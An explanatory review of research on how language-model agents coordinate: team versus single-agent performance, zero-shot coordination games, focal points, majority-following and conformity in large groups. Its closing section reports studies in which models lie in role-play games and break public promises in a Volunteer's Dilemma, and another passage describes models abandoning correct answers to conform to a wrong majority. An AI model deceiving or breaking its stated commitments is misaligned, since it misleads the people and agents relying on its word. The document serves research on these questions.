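It would be easy to conclude from the 45% threshold that better models are worse at working together. But the advantage of a team can shrink while its coordination stays exactly the same. Suppose a team solves 27% of the tasks that a single agent would fail, and spoils 33% of those that the agent would get right. If the single agent's success rate is s, the team's advantage is

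0.27(1 − s) − 0.33s

| Single agent | Team | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | +9 points |
| 45% | 45% | 0 |
| 60% | 51% | −9 points |

The team does better in each row than in the one before, but it always rescues the same share of the single agent's failures and spoils the same share of its successes. Its advantage over the single agent disappears only because a better agent has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil. Even if the more capable model also coordinated better, so that the team spoiled only 20% of the single agent's successes, the team in the last row would reach 59%, slightly less than the agent alone.

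Kim and colleagues' data fit this reading. More capable models did better in every arrangement, including teams, and the researchers saw no sudden jump among the most capable models. It is harder to tell whether the teams also coordinated better, because each member was better at its own part of the job. Xin Liu, one of the researchers, stressed in VentureBeat's *Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI* that even as models improve, teams can still help with tasks that divide naturally.

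A drop in performance from working alone to working in a team can still reveal a coordination problem if the same model is tested both ways. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, an article on Khatua and colleagues' experiments, reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs. The same models could write the code alone, so lack of coding skill does not explain the loss. But a larger loss in a stronger model would not prove that it coordinates worse, because it has more solo successes to lose. Researchers could test each model on the same tasks alone and in teams, then report what share of its solo failures the team solves and what share of its solo successes the team fails. Those two rates would allow a fairer comparison between models than the team's advantage does.

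## Whether agents can coordinate with an unfamiliar partner

Most tests of language-model teams use copies of one model, but an agent that negotiates a delivery or edits shared code may meet an agent from another company. With no shared history, each has to guess how the other will interpret its actions. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in games small enough to work out the best move by hand, and found that leading models often chose badly. Shashank Chirra also led the 2026 study in which coding agents coordinated well in Overcooked and Yokai, and the two papers seem to support opposite conclusions.

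### The Cat and Dog game

Alice can see whether the animal on her side of a wall is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. They share one score. Alice moves first and has four options:

- She can remove the wall, which costs 5 points but lets Bob see the animal.
- She can turn on a light on Bob's side for free.
- She can leave the light off, also for free.
- She can end the game for 1 point.

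Bob then either guesses, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or ends the game for half a point.

If Alice removes the wall, Bob guesses correctly and the pair earns 10 − 5 = 5. The light could earn the full 10, but only if both players take "on" to mean the same animal, and nothing in the rules favours either meaning. Suppose a share p of possible partners read the light as Alice intends and the rest read it the opposite way. Signalling then earns an average of

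10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Signalling averages more than 5 only if p, the share of partners who use Alice's convention, is above 0.75. It averages 0 if partners split evenly and 4 if 70% of them share her convention. If a fifth of partners are cautious and end the game whenever they see an ambiguous light, the threshold rises to about 81% of the remaining partners.

Once Alice has signalled, guessing beats the half point for Bob if he is more than 52.5% sure what she meant. He should therefore guess if he is 60% sure, although Alice should not have signalled if she was 60% sure.

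An agent tested only with its own copy has no reason to remove the wall, because any convention the two copies share earns 10.

### What the models did

Hayler and colleagues used two simple scaffolds. A text agent chooses each move in reply to a prompt, while a code agent writes a program for both roles in a single response. The researchers told the agents that they would play with independently developed partners and asked them to maximise their score with those partners.

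Text agents from different companies scored well below 5 when paired with one another. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", then decided that turning the light on usually means the first option, cat. It considered removing the wall but chose to try for 10 points. GPT-5.2 decided that the natural convention was "light on = dog". Gemini had a stable convention and did well with copies of itself, but GPT-5.2 had no information about that convention.

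The researchers also gave each model the same situation 100 times. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, two small open-weight models, almost always removed the wall when playing Alice. When playing Bob, they almost always ended the game if they saw an unexplained signal. Qwen3-Max-Thinking has about a trillion parameters, roughly 70 times as many as Qwen3-14B, and is much better at mathematics and coding. As Alice, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so two copies of this model would guess right half the time and average 0, which is less than Alice could get by ending the game at once.

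This result is a counterexample to the idea that larger models coordinate better, but the two Qwen models differ in training as well as size, so the result can't be attributed to size alone. The comparison also covers only one game.

A code agent's score with a copy of itself can greatly overstate how well it coordinates with an unfamiliar partner. Five models' programs averaged 9.75 when the same program played both roles, 2.4 when paired with a program from a separate run of the same model, and −0.5 when paired with a program from a different model. GPT-5.2's programs scored 9.5 with one another and −3.0 with other models' programs. Many programs relied on alphabetical order, which puts cat before dog, but they ordered the light's states differently. Some put "on" first, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which put "off" first.

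### The same game in other words

If a model reasons from the payoffs, renaming things should not affect how it plays. Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light. The GPT models then removed the wall more often, and the two small models that had played well removed it less often. Translating the rules into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game as Alice. German also reverses the alphabetical convention, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Qwen3-14B had therefore found the right policy for one wording of the game, so its first result is weaker evidence of understanding than it seemed.

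In another version, the prompt told the model that its partner was an identical instance of itself. Signalling is then a reasonable gamble, since a model that always gives the light the same meaning could earn 10 every time. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, but it turned the light on for both animals, so the signal was useless. Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed the wall about half the time when they saw a dog, down from over 95%. The models acted as if they shared a convention with their copies, although they had none.

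Hayler and colleagues suggest that the models may reason poorly about what a partner will believe or may fail to notice that no convention exists, but their experiments do not distinguish between these two possible causes.

### More reasoning and newer models

Longer reasoning did not help the smaller commercial models. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.9 at the highest, because it more often reasoned its way to a convention that its partner did not share. Grok 4.1 Fast scored between −0.8 and 1.2, and the differences were small enough to be chance. Some reasoning still seems necessary, since Qwen3-14B and OLMo both played much worse with it switched off.

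With newer models, the researchers recorded how often Alice removed the wall.

| Model | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Reasoning clearly helped Opus 5, and probably Grok 4.5. Sol is more capable than GPT-5.2 but removed the wall far less often. Google's models changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 3 Pro had relied on its own convention, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned exactly 5 points in all 20 of its games as Alice, with four different partners, which means it removed the wall every time. General capability therefore predicts little about whether a model removes the wall, at least for models that choose their moves directly.

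### A shared definition of good coordination

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, and add it to their agents' prompts. Under their version, an agent must reject any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention. A convention is arbitrary if an equivalent one could replace it, or if two players in the same position could swap roles. "Light on means cat" is arbitrary because "light on means dog" would work equally well, so Alice should remove the wall.

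This is coordination without prior agreement only in a loose sense, because the developers do agree on a general principle. They could, however, adopt that principle before knowing what games their agents will play.

The definition worked completely in Cat and Dog. When Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played in every combination, their average score was 3.3 without help, 4.3 with worked examples from three other games, and 5.0 with the definition. Each combination played only five games, so the gain from examples could be chance. The definition also nearly gives away the answer to this game. The result shows that models can apply the principle when given it, but not that they would think of it themselves.

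Results across all nine games are more mixed. The table shows how often, in percent, two copies of a text agent failed badly without and with the definition.

| Game | The pair's task | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal or pay to reveal | 53 → 0 | 9 → 0 |
| Ad Hoc Conventions | Play ten rounds of a similar game | 4 → 0 | 16 → 0 |
| Ad Hoc, permuted signals | The same, without knowing which button sends which signal | 8 → 4 | 14 → 2 |
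| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card, with one best plan | 23 → 5 | 10 → 18 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a card, with two equally good plans | 21 → 3 | 20 → 13 |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that cannot hold both for long | 14 → 30 | 10 → 10 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel with room for one in the middle | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| Matrix Game | Choose a row and a column that pay off together | 34 → 3 | 22 → 16 |
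| Permuted Levers | Pull the same one of five levers | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |

Hayler and colleagues count seven of the nine games as having high failure rates without the definition. This overstates the failures in Ad Hoc Conventions, where Grok failed in 4% of games and averaged 96 points out of 100. Over ten rounds, players can try out a meaning for a signal and keep it if it works. The definition removed the last few failures, but it also made the agents give up points to reveal the answer in every round, so both models' scores dropped to 50. An agent that follows the definition can be too cautious to learn a convention, even when it has enough rounds to do so.

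The definition has another drawback in Brittle Bridge. Without it, both agents in some Grok pairs stayed on the bridge and lost 1,000 points when it collapsed. With the definition, they stopped doing this, and the average score rose from −150 to −16. But more pairs failed to get across because each agent waited for the other to go first, and a rule against arbitrary roles does not determine which agent should.

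The definition helped code agents less. It raised the scores of programs from different models from −0.5 to 4.5 in Cat and Dog, but lowered them from 9.5 to 7.1 in Tiny Hanabi Fixed. That game has a safe option worth 8 points and two equally good signalling plans worth 10. Nearly all the programs had chosen the same plan, matching the letters A and C to the cards 1 and 2 in order, so using that convention was the right decision even though it was arbitrary.

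A language model also wrote and revised definitions automatically. The system tested each definition by having separately written programs play Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge with one another, and kept the definitions that scored best. The best one is a single sentence telling agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations. It raised Grok's average score as a text agent above its average with the handwritten definition. Scores also improved modestly between programs from different models, but not between programs from separate runs of the same model.

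### Focal points

The alphabetical plan in Tiny Hanabi Fixed is what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone for reasons unrelated to its payoff. When two people try to name the same number from 1 to 100 without talking, they match much more often than the 1% expected from random choices, because many people choose 1, 50 or 100.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether models find the same focal points as people. They used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and about 50 in Nottingham. One question offers five times of the week, including Friday lunchtime and Saturday night. Under the "pick" instruction, participants choose any option. Under "guess", they try to name what a partner chose, and under "coordinate", both partners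 try to give the same answer.

The score starts from the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. If n people answer and m₁ of them choose the first option, m₂ the second and so on, this probability is

[m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + …] ÷ [n(n − 1)]

Aharon and colleagues take the probability that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer and multiply it by the number of options. Random answers therefore score about 1, and complete agreement on a five-option question scores 5. If 30 of 50 people choose Saturday night and five choose each of the other four times, the probability is 0.39 and the score is 1.9.

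The study covers more than 20 models. The table shows average scores for two families, pooling answers from three Llama models with 70 billion parameters and from two Qwen models with 72 billion.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
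| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Most of the models' agreement seems to come from tending to make the same choices anyway, and only a little from taking a partner into account. The models match or beat people in nearly every row, which Aharon and colleagues describe as a remarkable ability to coordinate without communication. But they agreed almost as much in the "pick" rows, which involve no partner, as when they had to coordinate. People's scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham when they had to coordinate, while Llama's rose by 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both cities.

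An agent's habits help it coordinate only if its partner shares them. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, people clearly did better than the pool did in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate". GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, was also a worse partner for people than another person was. When the researchers mixed its answers with human ones, the score under "coordinate" was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

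*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) also found that agreement among copies of the same model varied by model. The copies wanted the same goal and had to settle who got it without discussion. Copies of five of the seven models agreed on over 90% of conflicts in the first round, but copies of two Llama models agreed on only 71% and 61%.

### Where the models' choices differ from people's

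In Nottingham, the models failed mostly on questions that depend on culture or on common sense about numbers. Asked to guess which of 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 a partner would say, people mostly chose 2000. Models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list, a reason unlikely to occur to a human partner. From a list of prizes, most people chose "win money", while models trying to coordinate tended to choose "win chocolate".

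The models also often chose the first option, arguing that another model would do the same, but the researchers had shuffled the list, so the first option varied. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B wrote longer justifications but often still chose the first option.

Prompts changed the results a good deal. Telling models that they and their partner came from Nottingham, and asking them to choose as a local would, raised Llama's "coordinate" score for Nottingham from 2.50 to 2.66 and Qwen's from 2.14 to 2.31. This prompt gives both sides shared background that they would otherwise have to guess. In a question about Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, a prompt to pick the odd one out led the models to agree almost completely on Ontario, the only one outside the United States. People had favoured Florida, so the models' higher score would not have helped them coordinate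 with a human partner.

People also adapt to a particular partner over time. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs played a game in which one player describes an item and the other has to identify it. Human pairs shortened their descriptions as they played and developed their own terms. Pairs of models also succeeded, but their effort stayed the same, and agents that had never played together overlapped in wording as much as partners did. The models' success was therefore not evidence that they had learned anything about their partners.

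### A comparison of two sizes

Aharon and colleagues' clearest result on model size comes from a bargaining game. Two players each see a board with several discs and privately assign every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the player it was assigned to gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. The researchers matched the models' choices against recorded choices from 93 students.

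With no added advice in the prompt, GPT-oss-20B averaged 28.5 points and its human partners averaged 18.8. GPT-oss-120B also averaged 28.5, but its partners averaged 32.0. The larger model caused fewer disputes, and the human players received nearly all the benefit. The average combined score was 47.3 with the smaller model and 60.6 with the larger one, compared with 51.5 for two humans.

This supports the claim that larger models coordinate better, and is a fairer comparison than the two Qwen models because OpenAI released both sizes as one family. But there are only two sizes, and the larger one may simply be better at reading coordinates and judging which player is closer to a disc. A fixed rule that assigns every disc to the nearest player scored a total of 65.6, higher than either model. Raising the reasoning level did not reliably improve the payoffs.

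### Why coding agents did so much better

Chirra and colleagues suggest that their coding agents succeeded where the earlier ones failed because the models were newer and because the agents could test and revise their programs instead of writing them in one pass. Hayler and colleagues' code agents ran on GPT-5.2 and other models of its generation. The games also differed, which may be another reason.

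Newer models clearly write programs that work better with unfamiliar partners. In the wide demonstration kitchen, programs written in a single pass, without any testing, averaged 7 points in cross-play for GPT-5.6 Luna, 76 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 186 for GPT-6 Astra.

But a newer model is not enough in every setting. As a text agent in Cat and Dog, Sol used the light about 90% of the time, with no good reason to expect its partner to understand. Yet Sol did well in the simple grounded kitchen, where the choice is similar: a cook can send a signal, which loses no points, or press a button that shows the recipe but loses 5. Each dish gains or loses 20 points, so a signal that the other cook understands with probability p earns 40p − 20 on average, while the button guarantees 15. Signalling is better only if p is above 0.875, an even higher threshold than in Cat and Dog. Conventional agents trained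 in self-play relied on signals and averaged −55 with unfamiliar partners. Sol's single-pass programs averaged 130 both with themselves and with one another, so they can hardly have depended on private signals.

The model is the same in both cases and had no chance to test its program, so neither a newer model nor testing explains this difference. Writing a program may encourage more careful thought about possible partners than choosing one move does. The games may also encourage different choices. Cat and Dog offers a light that seems made for signalling, whereas a cook would have to invent a code out of movements or objects, and pressing the button is easier. The instructions are a less likely explanation, because in both studies they included a warning to code-writing models about incompatible conventions, though in different words.

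Repeated testing could even do harm in Cat and Dog. The coding agents can only run their programs in self-play, where signalling scores 10 and removing the wall scores 5. A model that relied on these scores would choose signalling, which is the wrong policy with an unfamiliar partner. Testing is more useful in Overcooked, where many programs fail because of ordinary mistakes, such as two cooks blocking each other, that self-play exposes. Self-play still cannot show whether a stranger would understand a signal. In the wide test-time kitchen, revision raised Astra's self-play score from 190 to 214, while its cross-play score went from 185 to 177, a change within the margin of error.

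The games also differ in whether players can correct a mistake. A player in Cat and Dog gets one chance, but cooks in the test-time kitchens can see that a delivery was wrong and change what a signal means. Ad Hoc Conventions also allows correction, but the older models' programs still averaged only 25 points with programs from other models, compared with 96 with themselves. They could have earned twice as much as that 25 by always revealing the answer. GPT-5.5, which came between the two generations and could revise its programs, had mixed results in the test-time kitchens, with cross-play scores of 33 in the simple one and 195 in the wide one.

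The most plausible reading is that newer models have become better at writing programs that can recover from a misunderstanding but remain unreliable when a single ambiguous signal decides the outcome. Nobody has tested this directly. Chirra and colleagues did not run their coding agents on Cat and Dog or the other small games.

The missing comparison would give GPT-5.2 and Astra the same games, once with a single pass and once with testing and revision. Cat and Dog, Ad Hoc Conventions and one Overcooked kitchen would be enough to distinguish the three explanations. If Astra's programs removed the wall in Cat and Dog, newer models would have learned to recognise when no convention exists. If they used the light, the success in Overcooked would depend more on the game. The small games would be cheap to run, since Hayler and colleagues spent about $1,000 on model fees for all their experiments.

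## Whether agreement in large groups counts as coordination

*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) reported that several hundred copies of a language model can settle on one choice without a leader or any instruction to agree. More capable models could agree in larger groups. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. The new title is more careful, because an agent can follow a majority without working out what the other agents want or will do.

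### A choice between two letters

De Marzo and colleagues start half the agents in a group with the option "k" and half with "z". At each step, a randomly chosen agent sees a list of the other agents with their current options and chooses which option to support. This repeats until everyone agrees or time runs out. Agents have no memory, do not see their own previous choice and gain nothing by agreeing. The researchers use letters because models strongly prefer some words, such as "yes" over "no", and they swap the two letters at random during each run to cancel out any remaining preference.

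Each run had a group of 50 agents and lasted for an average of ten choices per agent. All 20 runs with Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo ended in unanimous agreement, while none with Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Groups using Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards agreement but had not reached it when the runs ended.

### The majority force

The majority's lead, m, is the number of agents supporting k minus the number supporting z, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone supports k. The probability that an agent chooses k is then roughly

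P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1 as k gains support. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, sets how steep the curve is.

| Majority force β | Chance of choosing k when 30 of 50 support it | When 45 of 50 support it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 83% |
| 3 | 77% | 99% |

The formula fitted nine of the ten models. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

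Physicists use the same formula in a simple model of a magnet, where each atom acts like a compass needle that can point up or down. The other atoms pull it towards the direction most of them point in, while heat makes it flip at random. At low temperatures, which correspond to a high β, the pull outweighs the heat and the atoms line up. At high temperatures they stay mixed. The shared formula lets researchers apply known results about magnets to groups of agents, but it doesn't explain why a language model follows the majority.

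One of those results is a threshold at β = 1. Suppose 52% of a large group supports k, so m is 0.04. The next agent chooses k with a probability of 54% if β is 2, so the lead tends to grow, but only 51% if β is 0.5, so the lead tends to shrink. Below the threshold, a group stays near an even split and can agree only by chance.

Full agreement needs a higher β. At β = 2, a large group settles at about 98% support for one option, because agents still occasionally pick the other. An agent that sees everyone else supporting k picks z with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. Unanimity becomes likely when that number falls below 1, which happens when

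β > (ln N) ÷ 2

De Marzo and colleagues derive this condition from the size of the group's random fluctuations, but counting dissenters gives the same answer.

| Agents in the group | β needed | Chance of leaving a unanimous group at that β |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.7 | 3.2% |
| 80 | 2.2 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.1% |

The condition is approximate because De Marzo and colleagues drop a constant that would raise each β by about 0.35. The time a group needs to agree grows only with the logarithm of its size when β is high enough, but exponentially when β is too low. With a low β, a large group could therefore agree in theory but won't in practice.

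### The largest groups that could agree

For most models, β fell as the group grew, while the β needed for agreement rose. The group size at which the two meet is an estimate of the largest group that can reliably agree.

| Model | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | At least 1,000, the largest group tested |

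These versions all date from 2024, so the limits say little about current models.

AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release on the study, compares these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 200 relationships without rigid rules. It concludes that language models are much better than people at reaching a shared solution. But no people took part in the experiment, and maintaining 200 relationships is very different from reading a list of votes. If 1,000 people could see a live tally on a screen, they could probably also agree on a letter.

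De Marzo and colleagues also found that the limit grows roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. That trend rests on at most eight models. They left out Claude 3 Opus because of its cost, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they never found its limit. Newer models also don't always have higher limits, as GPT-4o's was less than a tenth of that of GPT-4 Turbo, a slightly older model.

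Weaker models might lose count in a long list. To test this, the researchers asked each model which letter was more frequent in a sequence. With 501 letters and a nearly even split, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. GPT-3.5 Turbo could therefore identify a majority about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, which followed majorities closely. This suggests that β measures a model's inclination to follow a majority more than its skill at identifying one, and a lack of inclination to copy strangers' votes is not obviously a failure.

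That inclination also depends on wording. The main prompt describes the other agents as "your friends", which may encourage agreement. Two of the five prompts tested changed Llama 3 70B's behaviour so much that the formula no longer fitted well. The most advanced models were more stable.

### Larger groups and larger models

A claim that agreement emerges "with scale" could mean with more agents or with a bigger model. In the 2025 study, adding agents made agreement harder, while using a more capable model made it easier. The study did not isolate the effect of model size, because it compared models from different companies.

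*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, comes closer. It compared two sizes of model in each of three open-weight families: Gemma 3 at 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 at 14 and 32 billion. In every family, the larger model had the higher β for most of the opinions tested, although the difference was large only for Qwen2.5. Larger models therefore seem to follow majorities more closely, at least over this narrow range of sizes.

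The follow-up also casts doubt on the limits. With three newer models, β stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents. If β doesn't fall with group size, a model with a β of 4.6 could reach agreement among 10,000 agents. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the follow-up used real opinions instead of letters and called the others "AI agents" instead of friends. Still, the weakening of the majority force in larger groups may have been specific to the older models.

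### Conventions learned in pairs

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies the naming game, which repeatedly pairs two random agents. Both agents choose one of two words at the same time, and each gains 100 points if the words match or loses 50 if they don't. Agents remember only their last five pairings and never see the rest of the group. The prompt tells them to maximise their own score and doesn't mention a group.

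An agent that remembers up to five pairings can be in any of 1,365 states. Flint and colleagues measured how likely a model was to choose each word in every state, then used those probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run directly. They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and the Qwen model QwQ-32B, with 11 pairs of words.

Groups of 24 usually settled on one word, but often not the word that a single agent's first choice would suggest. Flint and colleagues saw three patterns:

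- Groups amplified a preference. Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on it more often than their initial leaning would suggest.
- Groups created a preference. Agents with no initial leaning between "White" and "African" settled on "African" more often.
- Groups reversed a preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

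A reversal is possible because an agent's initial preference alone determines its first choice, but not its later ones. Suppose agents slightly prefer word A at first, but after a failed match they switch to B more readily than to A. The group can then drift towards B even though most agents began with A.

Larger groups were more predictable. Groups of three GPT-4o agents settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 practically every time. A few lucky matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so even a weak bias towards one word prevails.

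The group size at which the result became certain, or tipping size, ranged from two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". A group above the tipping size agrees on the same word every time, whereas a group above De Marzo and colleagues' limit stops agreeing. However, large Llama groups often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

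Flint and colleagues varied the number of agents, not the size of the model, so their results are not evidence that larger models form conventions more easily. The conventions also differed between models. Given "her" and "his", groups running on QwQ and Phi-4 favoured "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his", although single agents had started with almost the same preferences. If members of groups with different conventions met, they would probably choose different words at first, like robots from separate training runs that keep to different sides of a corridor.

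### Conformity without coordination

Conformity means adopting a choice because others have made it. In coordination, an agent's best action depends on what the others do. In the letter experiment, an agent scores nothing whether it agrees or not, so no action is best and the experiment measures conformity. The naming game rewards agents for matching, so a shared word there is a real convention. It is a simple one, because an agent can reach it by repeating whatever worked recently, without considering what its partner believes.

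Agents need little to do well in the letter experiment. If every agent ran the rule "choose whichever option has more supporters", β would be infinite and a group of any size would agree quickly. This one-line program would outperform every language model in the study, even though it has no shared goal, can't divide up a job and doesn't represent what other agents intend.

De Marzo agrees, calling majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself" in Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. He warns mainly against treating the result as evidence that agents can collaborate on complex tasks. The stronger reading comes mostly from the title of the study's first version and from coverage of the study.

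Following the majority can still be useful. If a thousand agents have to pick a file format and any format would work, copying the most common choice saves a lot of discussion. But conformity can also lead a group away from the right answer. Dolan describes another experiment by De Marzo's group, in which models judged the lengths of lines. The models were always right when working alone, but began to give wrong answers after reading that other participants had chosen the wrong line.

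Groups can also get stuck on opinions their members would not otherwise favour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues added a term h to the formula to represent a model's own preference, so that an agent responds to m + h instead of m alone. An agent will usually go against its preference when the majority's lead is larger than h. With Gemma 3 27B, groups of 50 always ended up supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever their initial split. On whether to classify people by self-identified gender or biological sex, groups that started evenly split moved to self-identification, but groups that started with 90% favouring biological sex nearly always stayed with it. Groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. Both outcomes are unanimous, so unanimity alone can't show that a group has chosen well.

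### Tasks that need more than agreement

A better test is to give the same agents several joint tasks and see whether those that agree easily can also divide up roles. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) did this with networks of 4 to 16 copies of a model, in which each agent could message only its neighbours. The table shows how often the whole network succeeded, as a percentage.

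| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choose the same number, 0 or 1 | 100 | 99 | 92 | 99 |
| Elect exactly one leader | 96 | 89 | 92 | 86 |
| Form pairs without conflicts | 55 | 75 | 33 | 12 |
| Join a different group from every neighbour | 58 | 62 | 22 | 5 |
| Choose a minimal set of coordinators | 40 | 73 | 27 | 22 |

GPT-4.1 mini matched Gemini 2.5 Pro at agreeing on a number but was far behind at forming pairs and choosing different groups. Testing only agreement would have missed nearly all of the difference between them. The agents sometimes settled on a plan too late to carry it out, or followed a plan without telling their neighbours.

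Agreement is also easier to reach by accident. Copies of one model may all answer 1 out of habit, whereas a single clash between neighbours spoils the grouping task. The models could sometimes take different roles when electing a leader, perhaps because a simple rule, such as choosing the first name in the alphabet, is enough. But when Grötschla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks of 100 agents, success fell to nearly zero on every task, including agreeing on a number. Those agents had to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, while De Marzo's agents could each see everyone's choice.

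Seeing what others do can make a group worse off. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model play six games, and varied how many of the others' past choices each copy could see. More information helped or made no difference in three games where individual and group interests mostly coincided. It tended to lower the group's score in the other three, where agents could free-ride on others' contributions or had to avoid crowding the same place. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, groups did best when agents saw nobody else's choices.

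De Marzo expects goals and rewards to make coordination easier than it was in his experiment, but these results suggest that the effect depends on what is rewarded. In the crowding game, the copies tended to avoid what others had just done. But if they all avoid a crowded bar on the same night, it is empty, and if they all return the next night, it is crowded again. The evidence comes from one small model, and with only six games, even a perfect split between the two kinds of game would barely reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

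More capable models can have the same problem. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), 11 agents repeatedly chose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side won. A single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent had a small and uncertain advantage over ten copies of the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When six of the 11 ran on Pro, the Pro agents did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. When all six choose the same side, they are the majority and lose, however well each one reasons about the other five.

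Chong and colleagues then gave each agent a private random number that it could use to break away from the others, for instance by choosing one side if the number was below 0.5 and the other side if it was above. The agents rarely based their choices on the number, and the Pro agents' advantage did not return. This was a small pilot with one pair of models, but Chong and colleagues also cite a study by Ballestero and colleagues that paired each of 16 models with a copy of itself and rewarded them for choosing differently. The copies still made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

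## Whether bluffing comes with scale

Predictable bluffs fail because opponents learn when to call them, much as copies of a model lose a crowding game when they predictably choose the same side. Most of the evidence that language models can bluff comes from games in which the prompt gives a model the role of villain and researchers count how often its deception succeeds. Newer models have usually done better than older ones. This is weaker evidence that scale produces bluffing than it seems, because the role calls for deception, the opponents are often poor at spotting lies, and newer models differ from older ones in much more than size.

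### What counts as a bluff

Suppose a model tells another player that a key is in the kitchen when it is in the bedroom. The model may have lost track of the key, in which case it isn't bluffing. Its prompt may have cast it as a murderer who must stop the others from escaping, so it lies because the role requires it. Without such a role, it may choose to bluff because it has worked out that sending the others to the kitchen will benefit it. A skilled bluffer also has to lie at the right frequency, because the other players will stop believing one that lies too often.

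*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts a model's output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of something that the model's training data or prompt establishes, and if a trusting listener who acted on it would help the model achieve the goals in its prompt. This definition excludes honest mistakes but includes lies that a role requires, so it can't by itself distinguish a model that chose to lie from one that followed instructions.

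*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) comes closer to examining lies that a model chooses because they benefit it. Nine models publicly announced what they would do in a game, then chose their move. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone benefits if at least one player makes a sacrifice, they lied between 35% and 41% of the time in groups of three to ten. But a broken promise isn't always a bluff, since a player that said it would hold back might volunteer because nobody else has offered, which leaves everyone better off. The experiment also varied the number of agents rather than the size of the model.

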